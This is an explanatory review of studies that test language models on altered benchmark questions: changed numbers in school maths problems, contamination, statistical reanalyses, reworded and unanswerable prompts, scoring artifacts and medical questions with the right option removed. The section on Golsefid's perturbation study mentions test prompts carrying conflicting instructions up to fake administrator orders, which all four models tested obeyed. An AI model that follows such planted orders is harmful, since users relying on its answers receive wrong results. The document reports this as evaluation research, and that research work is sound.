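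Some of these errors are hard to excuse. In one problem Liam buys school supplies, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Liam should pay today's price of $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. A less clear-cut problem is to work out how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, assuming the donation wouldn't be mentioned unless it mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with what they would expect of a grade-school student, but didn't test any students.

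"GSM-Symbolic" concluded that current models could not genuinely reason logically, and hypothesised that they instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The paper used "logical reasoning" to mean using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, so repeating memorised steps would not qualify.

### Contamination and freshly written questions

GSM8K has been on the internet since 2021, and developers collect much of their training data there, so some of the high scores may be due to contamination. Developers usually filter out text that overlaps heavily with a benchmark, but paraphrased copies can get through.

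Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, found an answer that looks very much like recall. In the original problem, someone has 15 litres of a peach drink that is two-thirds water, spills 6 litres of it, and adds the rest to 20 litres of a grape drink that is two-fifths water. The mixture contains 9 × 2/3 + 20 × 2/5 = 14 litres of water. An altered version made the peach drink 60% water, which changes the answer to 13.4. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick began with a solution that used two-thirds, which is not in the altered question. It then wrote several muddled steps using the correct 60%, but still answered 14.

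A more systematic test is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test using GSM1k, a set commissioned from human writers who had no help from language models. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,375 passed the checks, and the researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. To check that the two sets seemed alike, they asked people to pick the one GSM1k question out of five. People were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

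The most affected models scored 8% lower on the new questions. Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), as one would expect if they had seen the questions in training.

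Even so, contaminated models could do more than recite answers. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, none of which could have been in its training data. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose accuracy did not drop. Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model only, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

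### Why fifty variants are not fifty independent tests

Many readers took the GSM-Symbolic results to show that almost any model gets worse when the numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the basic experiment on 20 of the 25 models and found much weaker evidence for this.

Their main objection is that counting 5,000 answers, from 50 variants of each of 100 problems, greatly overstates the evidence. A model that mishandles the free hour in a car-hire problem will probably get most of that problem's variants wrong, and all those errors reflect one weakness. In the rerun, Gemma 2 27B got every variant right or every variant wrong for 56 of the 100 problems.

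The original analysis had a related flaw. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from the score on the originals. In their data Gemma 2 27B scored 92% on the originals and 88.3% on the variants, and its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The standard error of an average of 50 such scores is

2.6 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.37 points,

so a gap of 3.7 points looks overwhelming, at about ten standard errors. But the 92% comes from a single set of 100 questions. If the originals were no easier than the variants, their score would vary from the average as much as any other set's does, by about 2.6 points. The gap is then about 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a similar objection in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those critics'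 assumptions.

Długosz and colleagues used a *mixed model*, a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. For each language model they fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + u.

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so b measures how much harder the variants are. The random intercept, u, has one value for each template, shared by the original and all its variants. To estimate the uncertainty in b, the researchers drew 100 templates at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all versions of a problem together, and refitted the model. They repeated this 2,000 times.

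Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant fall in accuracy, one that would be unlikely (p below 0.05) if the variants were no harder. The table gives Długosz and colleagues' results for those eight. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of a correct answer on a variant. At an odds ratio of 0.5, for example, a model that gets a problem right 80% of the time would get the variant right 67% of the time.

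| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | p | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
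| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

Testing 20 models at this threshold would produce about one false alarm even if no model had a real problem. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's result remained statistically significant.

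The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the variants, and with only 100 original questions the test could easily miss a moderate fall. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which covers both a severe decline and a clear improvement. The nineteen falls are not independent evidence, however, because all the models answered the same questions. If the variants happened to be a little harder, every score would drop.

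Some results in the rerun also differed greatly from the 2024 figures. In 2024, the base version of Gemma 7B scored 50% on the original questions and 25.6% on the variants, but in the rerun it scored 48.0% and 47.7%. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the files for some models had changed since 2024. A copying error in the 2024 table could also explain the differences, since in five cases the table gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same score and standard deviation on the variants.

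### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants were slightly harder in one respect, because they contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had kept the ranges close to GSM8K's and judged the increase unimportant. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones in the variants. At the size where the two sets differed most, the share of numbers no larger than that size was 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

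To see whether this mattered, they gave each question a score equal to the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The score rises by one each time a number becomes ten times larger. The question about Valeria's toys scores about 7.4, and the one about Amina's scores about 4.5. When they added this score to the statistical model, the variants were no longer significantly harder for four of the eight language models.

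Larger numbers may not fully explain those four cases. The odds ratios moved closer to 1 but were still between 0.49 and 0.66, so part of the fall may be real and too small for this test to detect. The score is also crude, since it ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation required.

A second experiment separated arithmetic from reasoning more directly by having the eight models write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the calculations. Phi-2, which had lost 20 points on the variants, now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently set up many of the calculations it had been getting wrong. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral scored significantly lower on the variants only with the original style of worked examples, and the researchers found no better explanation for this than reliance on learned patterns.

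One answer can contain both kinds of error. Mistral 7B Instruct added Valeria's 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148, an arithmetic error. It then subtracted 238 from 158 instead of 158 from 238, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also counted logical errors separately from arithmetic ones. When the numbers in GSM8K questions changed, the rate of logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but by only about 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. It fell slightly for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. So some models, but not all, do seem to get the method wrong more often when only the numbers change.

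Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and left out OpenAI's four proprietary models. They also did not rerun the problems with extra steps or the ones with an irrelevant clause.

### Newer models on altered school problems

Singh and colleagues tested newer and mostly much larger models, released in 2024 and 2025, on three sets of variants. The first set contained five GSM-Symbolic variants of each of the 100 problems. The second, which they made themselves, kept the numbers and the answer but changed the story, so a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. The third applied both changes. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original questions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks the significant falls in the first column.

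| Model | New names and numbers | New story, same numbers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −3.4* | −4.8 | −6.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −3.5* | −1.4 | −4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −2.8* | −1.4 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −3.3* | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −2.4* | −1.7 | −3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1* | −3.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −0.5 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
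| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.3 |
| o3 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −1.7 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | −2.2 | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | −5.2* | −2.8 | −6.4 |

Every model scored slightly lower when the names and numbers were changed. The average drop was 2.4 points, and the drop was significant for seven of the 14 models. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. GPT-5.1's score fell more at the medium reasoning setting than at the minimal one.

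The study's headline figure, an average drop of about 28%, is much larger, but it comes from a filtered set of questions. Singh and colleagues gave the variants to three other models, and the strictest filter removed every variant that all three got right. For the questions with both changes, this cut the set from 2,525 to 391 and raised the average fall from 4.0 to 26.2 points. Removing easy questions lowers the scores on any test, and the researchers did not filter the originals this way. The unfiltered figures in the table are therefore a better guide to how much the changes themselves matter.

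Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. In one GSM-Symbolic template, a man sells the cod he has caught. Andre catches six cod in one variant and Faisal catches four in another, but both variants give only three weights, for the first, second and last fish. The question can be answered only if there are three fish, but a model that pointed this out would be marked wrong. One such template in a hundred could lower a careful model's score by up to a percentage point, a substantial part of an average fall of 2.4 points.

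The new stories have similar faults. In a problem that Singh and colleagues use to show how wording can confuse a model, Arjun goes to a shop with $1,100 and spends all but $11 on crackers and pretzels. In the altered version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets and had 1% of her money left. The answer stays at 1,088 baskets only if she started with $1,100. If she spent $1,100, as written, the answer is 1,099.

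*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. The model got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants right. It went from right to wrong on 18 pairs and from wrong to right on 5. If the pairs were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, and the failures may well cluster, since two of them involve the same problem about corn and cannoli.

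### Altered competition problems

School arithmetic tests can barely distinguish between models that all score above 95%. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies the template method to olympiad-level mathematics. Entrants in this competition try to tell which of the problems a model has solved it would still solve if they were changed. One template takes a geometry question about a triangle and turns the three side lengths into inputs, from which a short program computes the answer.

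The organisers published some examples of large drops in accuracy. GPT-5.2 solved the triangle problem 100% of the time in its original wording and 60% of the time in a rewording with the same meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 60% to 30% on another problem when the text contained typos. Qwen3.5 solved a third problem 60% of the time in its original form, 20% with renamed variables, 20% with irrelevant information added, and 10% with the same mathematics in a different setting. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20% after mathematicians made subtle edits that didn't change the answer.

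These are selected cases, each from a single problem, so they don't show how often such drops occur. All the percentages are multiples of ten, so the organisers probably made ten attempts at each version. With so few attempts, a drop from six correct answers to three, or a larger one, would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if both versions were equally hard. Qwen3.5's drop from 60% to 10% is harder to attribute to chance, though the organisers were looking for problems where models fail.

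Writing correct variants is also harder at this level. The answer to the triangle problem depends on a fraction, and the published program is limited to denominators below 1,000. Sides of 101, 127 and 39 meet the template's stated condition, but the correct denominator is 4,237,660, so the program would return a wrong answer. The organisers would have to choose numbers carefully to avoid marking correct solutions as wrong. GPT-5.2's result doesn't have this problem, because rewording doesn't change the numbers.

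### Which part of the original claim stands

Changing the names and numbers often seems to lower a model's score slightly, but it does not substantially lower scores in general. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points in the original study, and the newer models in the table lost between 0.5 and 5.2. A few models, such as Phi-2, had large falls. The causes differ from model to model and include memorised questions, arithmetic mistakes and faulty variants.

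The results with irrelevant clauses are much stronger. GPT-4o scored 63.1% with such a clause, 31.8 points lower than without one. Even if the 50 variants of each problem counted as a single answer, the standard error of that score would be about 5 points, so the statistical objections to the smaller drops hardly affect this one. Larger numbers can't explain it either, because the comparison is with other variants from the same templates. Ambiguous wording probably explains some of the errors, as in the problem about donated loaves, but it doesn't explain why a model would subtract small kiwis.

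This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues drew. The models of 2024 often used a number because it was in the problem, without checking whether it belonged in the calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this happened because the problems in the training data probably contained only the information needed to solve them. A model could do this and still reason correctly from the numbers it uses, so the failures do not show that it cannot reason at all.

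It is less clear how much irrelevant sentences still mislead newer models. The 14 models that Singh and colleagues tested lost an average of 5.4 points on GSM-Plus, another set of altered GSM8K problems, and the drop was significant for each model. But GSM-Plus also includes several other kinds of changes, and the average doesn't separate the effect of irrelevant sentences from the effects of the others.

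## Rewording questions, changing their format and replacing answer options

Changing the numbers in a school problem changes its answer, so a model can fail the new version through an arithmetic error. A tester can avoid this by keeping the problem and changing only its wording, layout, surrounding text or answer options. Most of these changes leave the right answer the same. Two of the tests below instead make the question unanswerable or remove the right option, and a competent answerer should then reject all the options.

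### Building a reformulation test

The tester starts by choosing a change that shouldn't matter to someone who knows the subject. Rewording is the obvious choice, but it can easily change the meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two pieces of text that mean the same thing, even if their wording and grammar differ. For example, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Removing just one word from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. Counting shared words therefore won't show whether two versions mean the same thing. The tester has to check each new version, by hand or with another language model, and discard any whose meaning has changed.

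The tester next grades the size of the change, since a model may cope with one spelling mistake but not with twenty. The model then answers the originals and the variants, and the tester compares both the total scores and the two answers to each question. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 84 of the variants. It may have lost six correct answers and gained none, or lost 16 and gained ten. The *McNemar test* uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong. If the rewording made no difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as six to nothing would then occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 16 to ten about a third of the time. The same six-point fall can therefore be fairly good evidence that the rewording affected the model's accuracy, or almost no evidence of it.

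### Seven kinds of change to 100 school problems

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies this procedure to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Six families of changes do not alter the correct answer: paraphrases, spelling mistakes and other noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, on-topic padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to point that out.

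A language model wrote 5,673 candidate tests, and automatic checks removed 1,200, leaving 4,473. Depending on the family, the checks confirmed that the numbers were intact, that the original problem still followed from the new text, and that any added sentences were irrelevant. For the seventh family, a language model had to confirm that the problem had no answer. Golsefid acknowledges that these automatic judgments still need to be compared with human ones.

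Each family has five levels of severity. For five of the families, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

score = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. Taking "not" out of Wahle's sentence scores only about 0.06, although it reverses the meaning. Turning "Avoid procrastination" into "Stop postponing what you seek to do" scores about 0.6 and changes nothing. The score measures the size of the edit, so the check on meaning has to be separate. If the generator aimed for level 3 and the result measured as level 2, the study counted it as level 2.

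Two figures summarise how a model holds up. *Stability* is accuracy with more weight on the larger edits:

Stability = sum of (correct × score) ÷ sum of scores,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take four tests with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A model that gets the first three right and the last one wrong has an accuracy of 75%, but its Stability is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5, because it failed on the largest edit.

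The *Collapse Point* is the first level at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. A model that solves 90% of the original problems has a threshold of 0.8 × 90% = 72%. If it scores 88%, 85%, 74%, 70% and 73% at the five levels, its Collapse Point is level 4, even though its accuracy rises back above the threshold at level 5.

The table gives Golsefid's Stability figures, with the Collapse Point in brackets where a model had one. The first row shows accuracy on the original questions.

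| Change | Tests | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 573 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Spelling mistakes and noise | 751 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (2) |
| Formatting | 818 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 605 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (1) | 0.73 |
| Padding | 737 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (3) | 0.78 |
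| Conflicting instructions | 600 | 0.87 (5) | 0.74 (5) | 0.69 (2) | 0.56 (4) |
| Unanswerable | 389 | 0.70 (3) | 0.66 (3) | 0.71 (3) | 0.77 (5) |

Paraphrasing hardly affected any of the four models. The two stronger ones, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also handled noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences and padding at every level. This is some evidence that irrelevant sentences mislead newer models less than they misled 2024 models, although these sentences may have been less distracting than the one about small kiwis. GPT-4o mini fell below its threshold at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4-mini, which is much weaker at solving problems, did not.

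Small differences in the table mean little because, as with GSM-Symbolic, the thousands of tests are built from 100 problems and so are not independent observations. The Collapse Point also favours weak models in one respect, because the threshold falls with a model's baseline accuracy. o4-mini counts as collapsed when its accuracy drops below 78%, but Phi-4-mini only below 58%.

All four models failed badly when the text contained conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions with words like "perhaps" at level 1 to fake orders from an administrator at level 5. These failures are weak evidence that a model doesn't understand arithmetic, because a model that obeys an order to use the wrong operation may still have understood the problem. Anyone who relies on the answer still gets a wrong one.

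### Problems that have no answer

The unanswerable problems come in five types, and the models' responses varied widely by type. The models declined or flagged 92–95% of the problems that lacked necessary information, 78–90% of those that cited fabricated evidence, 36–74% of those that asked for values nobody can know yet, and 33–67% of those about made-up things. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini objected only 7–8% of the time, while Phi-4-mini objected 47% of the time.

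An invented example of the last type is the question of how many loaves a bakery sells in a day if it opens 30 hours a day and sells four loaves an hour. The expected response is that a day has only 24 hours, but a model that simply multiplies will answer 120. An impossible premise is probably easier to overlook than a missing number, because the calculation can still go ahead. Yang and Wang's steel beams posed the same difficulty, since a model could produce figures for a beam that would already have collapsed.

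Golsefid's prompt for these problems also instructed the models not to invent an answer if the question had a false premise, an impossible scenario, made-up entities or missing information. This makes the low scores on impossible premises more striking and the high scores on missing information less impressive, since few users add such an instruction.

Some answers in the key are debatable. If a made-up creature eats three apples a day, 21 apples a week is a sensible answer, whether or not the creature exists. The five types also have no natural order of severity, so a Collapse Point of 3 in this family means only that the third type on the list was the first to cause trouble. The study does not report how often the models declined ordinary problems when given the same warning, so Phi-4-mini's lead may come from better judgement or from a general tendency to decline. GPT-4o mini marked all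 the responses in this family, including its own.

### Formatting and rigid scoring

Format changes barely affected the stronger models, which seems odd given earlier findings. Golsefid cites a 2024 result by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes alone moved a model's accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. Models have improved since then, but some of the sensitivity reported in older papers came from how researchers scored the answers.

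Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. They scored the results in two ways. The traditional way uses fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the probabilities the model gives the listed options, and for open questions it looks for an answer in an expected form or counts matching words. For the other, they showed a language model the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and asked whether the two answers mean the same thing.

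On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the fixed rules, depending on the template. With a language model as the judge, it scored about 90% under every template, with a standard deviation of half a point. (The paper gives the range as 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates, but 0.017 would fit.) The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Fixed rules can also work well if they are flexible enough. On the MATH benchmark, where the program recognised equivalent formulas, they gave nearly the same stable results as the judge.

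Hua and colleagues can't say how much of the 76-point swing came from rigid scoring, since they didn't rerun that experiment. But rigid scoring is still in use. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied how the prompt affects two medical models in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, and they marked an answer wrong whenever their program couldn't parse it. If one prompt leads a model to write its answers in an unexpected form, this method will record a loss of medical accuracy even if the answers are correct.

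Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring rather than the models. Their evidence is good for total scores, but individual answers were less stable. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The share ranged from 12% on SimpleQA to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The models ran without random sampling, so the templates presumably caused these changes, which mostly cancel out in the total. A user who asks a question once might therefore have gotten a better answer with different wording.

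### Conflicting judgments about related statements

Two wordings of a question should get the same answer. A tester can also check whether a model is consistent across statements when one follows from the other. In one of Wahle's examples, someone who accepts that "my chihuahua is sick" can't deny that "my dog is sick" when talking about the same pet.

Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, applied this idea to the plausibility of everyday events. For example, a model that finds it plausible that a kid likes marmalade should also find it plausible that a person likes food, because kids are people and marmalade is food. Porada found that systems built on language models gave inconsistent judgments as the words became more general or more specific. The main model was RoBERTa, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards,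 so the result is weak evidence about the models people use today. The method is still useful because it needs no answer key and a program can generate related statements from a dictionary of categories.

### Medical exam questions without the right option

In a multiple-choice question, the tester can replace the correct option with "none of the other answers". Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed this in *None of the Others* as a general test for memorisation. A model that has only learned to associate a question with its answer will no longer find that answer in the list, so it has to rule out all the other options to get the question right.

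The best-known use of the method is in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions passed. Dolan (2025) describes one of them in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. A newborn has an inward-turning foot, a condition that usually resolves on its own, and the original answer is "Reassurance". In the altered version, the model has to reject all the remaining original options.

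Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original correct | Altered correct | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
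| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

The article by Bedi and colleagues is inconsistent about which drop belongs to which of the three middle models. The table above follows the article's text. The article's own table, read with the numbering in its methods section, shows the smallest of the three drops for Claude and the largest for GPT-4o. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, clearly had the smallest drops of all, while Llama's wrong answers tripled from 13 to 39.

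The sample is small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. (Every printed bound is a multiple of 1/74, so the researchers seem to have calculated the intervals from 74 questions instead of 68.) The researchers report that even this drop is statistically significant. By an exact McNemar test, it would be significant only if six answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. With seven losses and one gain, the p-value would be 0.07. The significance of the larger drops doesn't depend on these details.

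Bedi and colleagues expect a model that reasons through a medical problem to score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. They take the drops in score as a sign of pattern matching. That conclusion would follow if the new format were no harder for someone who does reason through the problem.

### Whether the format is harder for everyone

People also score lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions, a relative drop of about 32%. The relative drop was about 10% for DeepSeek-R1, 17% for o3-mini, 30% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama. The comparison is rough because the students took a different exam, and no doctors sat the altered medical questions. Still, the two reasoning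 models lost less than the students did, and we wouldn't conclude from the students' drop that they couldn't reason.

One reason for the difficulty is that many exam questions ask for the best of the listed answers. A guide for exam writers, *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, warns against using "none of the above" when a question involves judgment and the options are not absolutely true or false, because the student then has to compare each option with every possible answer that isn't listed. In an example from Tam and colleagues, a question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but if the tester removes it, "an embryo" is close enough to look like the intended answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes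 that models answer multiple-choice questions by choosing whichever option seems least wrong. The clinician in the medical study rejected 32 of 100 questions to remove the clearest problems of this kind, which suggests that they are common.

Models also seem to avoid the option "none of the above" itself. In experiments by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 9% when this option replaced the correct answer. Random guessing among four options would have scored 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that "none of the above" is rarely the right answer in real exams and that models learned this in training.

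Tam and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B extra training on questions with a "none of the above" option. Its score when that option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2% and 63.6%). The training had made the model more likely to choose the option without teaching it more about the subjects, so a large part of the original drop in its score evidently came from how it tended to answer. The model also chose the option too readily in some cases, since its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when the option was present but wrong.

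That doesn't rule out memorisation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also tested models on a university entrance exam that has never been public. The models lost an average of 50% of their original score on that exam, compared with 57% on the public MMLU. If models had memorised public questions, we would expect a smaller loss on questions they can't have seen, though the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty. The researchers cite larger drops in the questions' original language as further evidence, but their accuracy figures don't support this. On MMLU, the average loss was 57% in the original English and 58% in Spanish translation.

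How far scores fall also depends on the subject. In tests of 28 models, Tam and colleagues found that scores fell more than three times as far in business ethics as in mathematics. Someone who has calculated that the answer is 40 and finds no 40 on the list can safely choose "none of the above". In ethics, and often in medicine, there is no such figure to look for, so the answerer has to judge whether each option is good enough.

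The medical experiment shows that the models often accepted a wrong answer when the right one was missing, but not that they were only matching patterns. A doctor who asks a model to choose among three mistaken diagnoses puts it in the same situation.

### Newer models and other medical tests

Other changes to the same exam lower accuracy less. Cai, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, added irrelevant medical details to MedQA questions and rewrote the questions with clinical phrasing and standard abbreviations. Clinicians validated the changes. Across nine models, accuracy dropped by at most 9.4%.

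Newer models also do much better when the right option is missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested four of them on 100 MedQA questions. The table gives the results in per cent. The last column is for questions with the patient's description removed, where the correct choice is a new option for "not enough information".

| Model | Correct on originals | Wrong when right option is missing | Wrong when patient description is missing |
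| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 12 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 6 | 15 |

Without the right option, the models lost 2 to 10 points, compared with 9 to 38 for the models in the 2025 study. A repeat with 300 questions gave similar error rates. Part of the improvement may come from the prompt, which included a note that one option might mean the answer wasn't listed. Afrasyab calls this a near-best case. Shuffling the options made no detectable difference to three of the models, and GPT-5.5 got four more questions right with the new order and made no new errors.

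The models did worse on MedMCQA, a benchmark from Indian medical entrance exams, where they were wrong on 25–41% of the questions that lacked the right option. With the patient description removed, the error rate rose to 86–92%, but this figure is an artifact. Many of the questions are short and have no real description to remove, so the models could still work out the answer and were marked wrong for giving it.

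Models still struggle with hard cases when the right answer is replaced. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, including complex real cases published by the American Medical Association's journal. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer in the journal cases, GPT-5.2 chose it only about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" 25% of the time when that was the replacement, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

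The three phrases aren't quite equivalent, although Guo and colleagues treat them all as ways to avoid a wrong answer. A model that recognises the disease and sees that it isn't on the list can truthfully choose "none of the above" but not "I don't know". Some of the fall from 50% to 25% may therefore reflect a correct reading of the options. It is harder to excuse the other half of the cases, in which GPT-5.2 chose a wrong diagnosis although "none of the above" was available. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, likewise found that highly accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain.

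Models also often fail to choose "none of the above" when it is a normal category and the correct answer. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o recognised between 9.5% and 27.3% of the bladder images in that category, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3 recognised 45.5% when given no worked examples.

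Real patients don't offer a list of options, so Afrasyab also tested open conversation. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the model noticed that something was missing or answered with unwarranted confidence. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rate of overconfident answers was 6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 14% for GPT-5.5 itself, 16% for Grok 4.3 and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the other three models were the judges, GPT-5.5's rate averaged 30%.

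Checking the altered questions mattered as much here as it did for the exam. Afrasyab, a physician, audited 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 were still answerable and that seven were writing or administrative tasks for which medical caution isn't the right standard.

The judges were also generally more lenient than doctors. In a sample of 50 answers, two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% suitably cautious, while the four language models accepted between 66% and 84%. Hua and colleagues had good results with such judges because theirs only had to decide whether an answer matched a known one. Here the judges had to decide how much caution was enough, and the two clinicians disagreed about that on 13 of the 50 answers.

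## Facts asked in reverse and rules applied in rare settings

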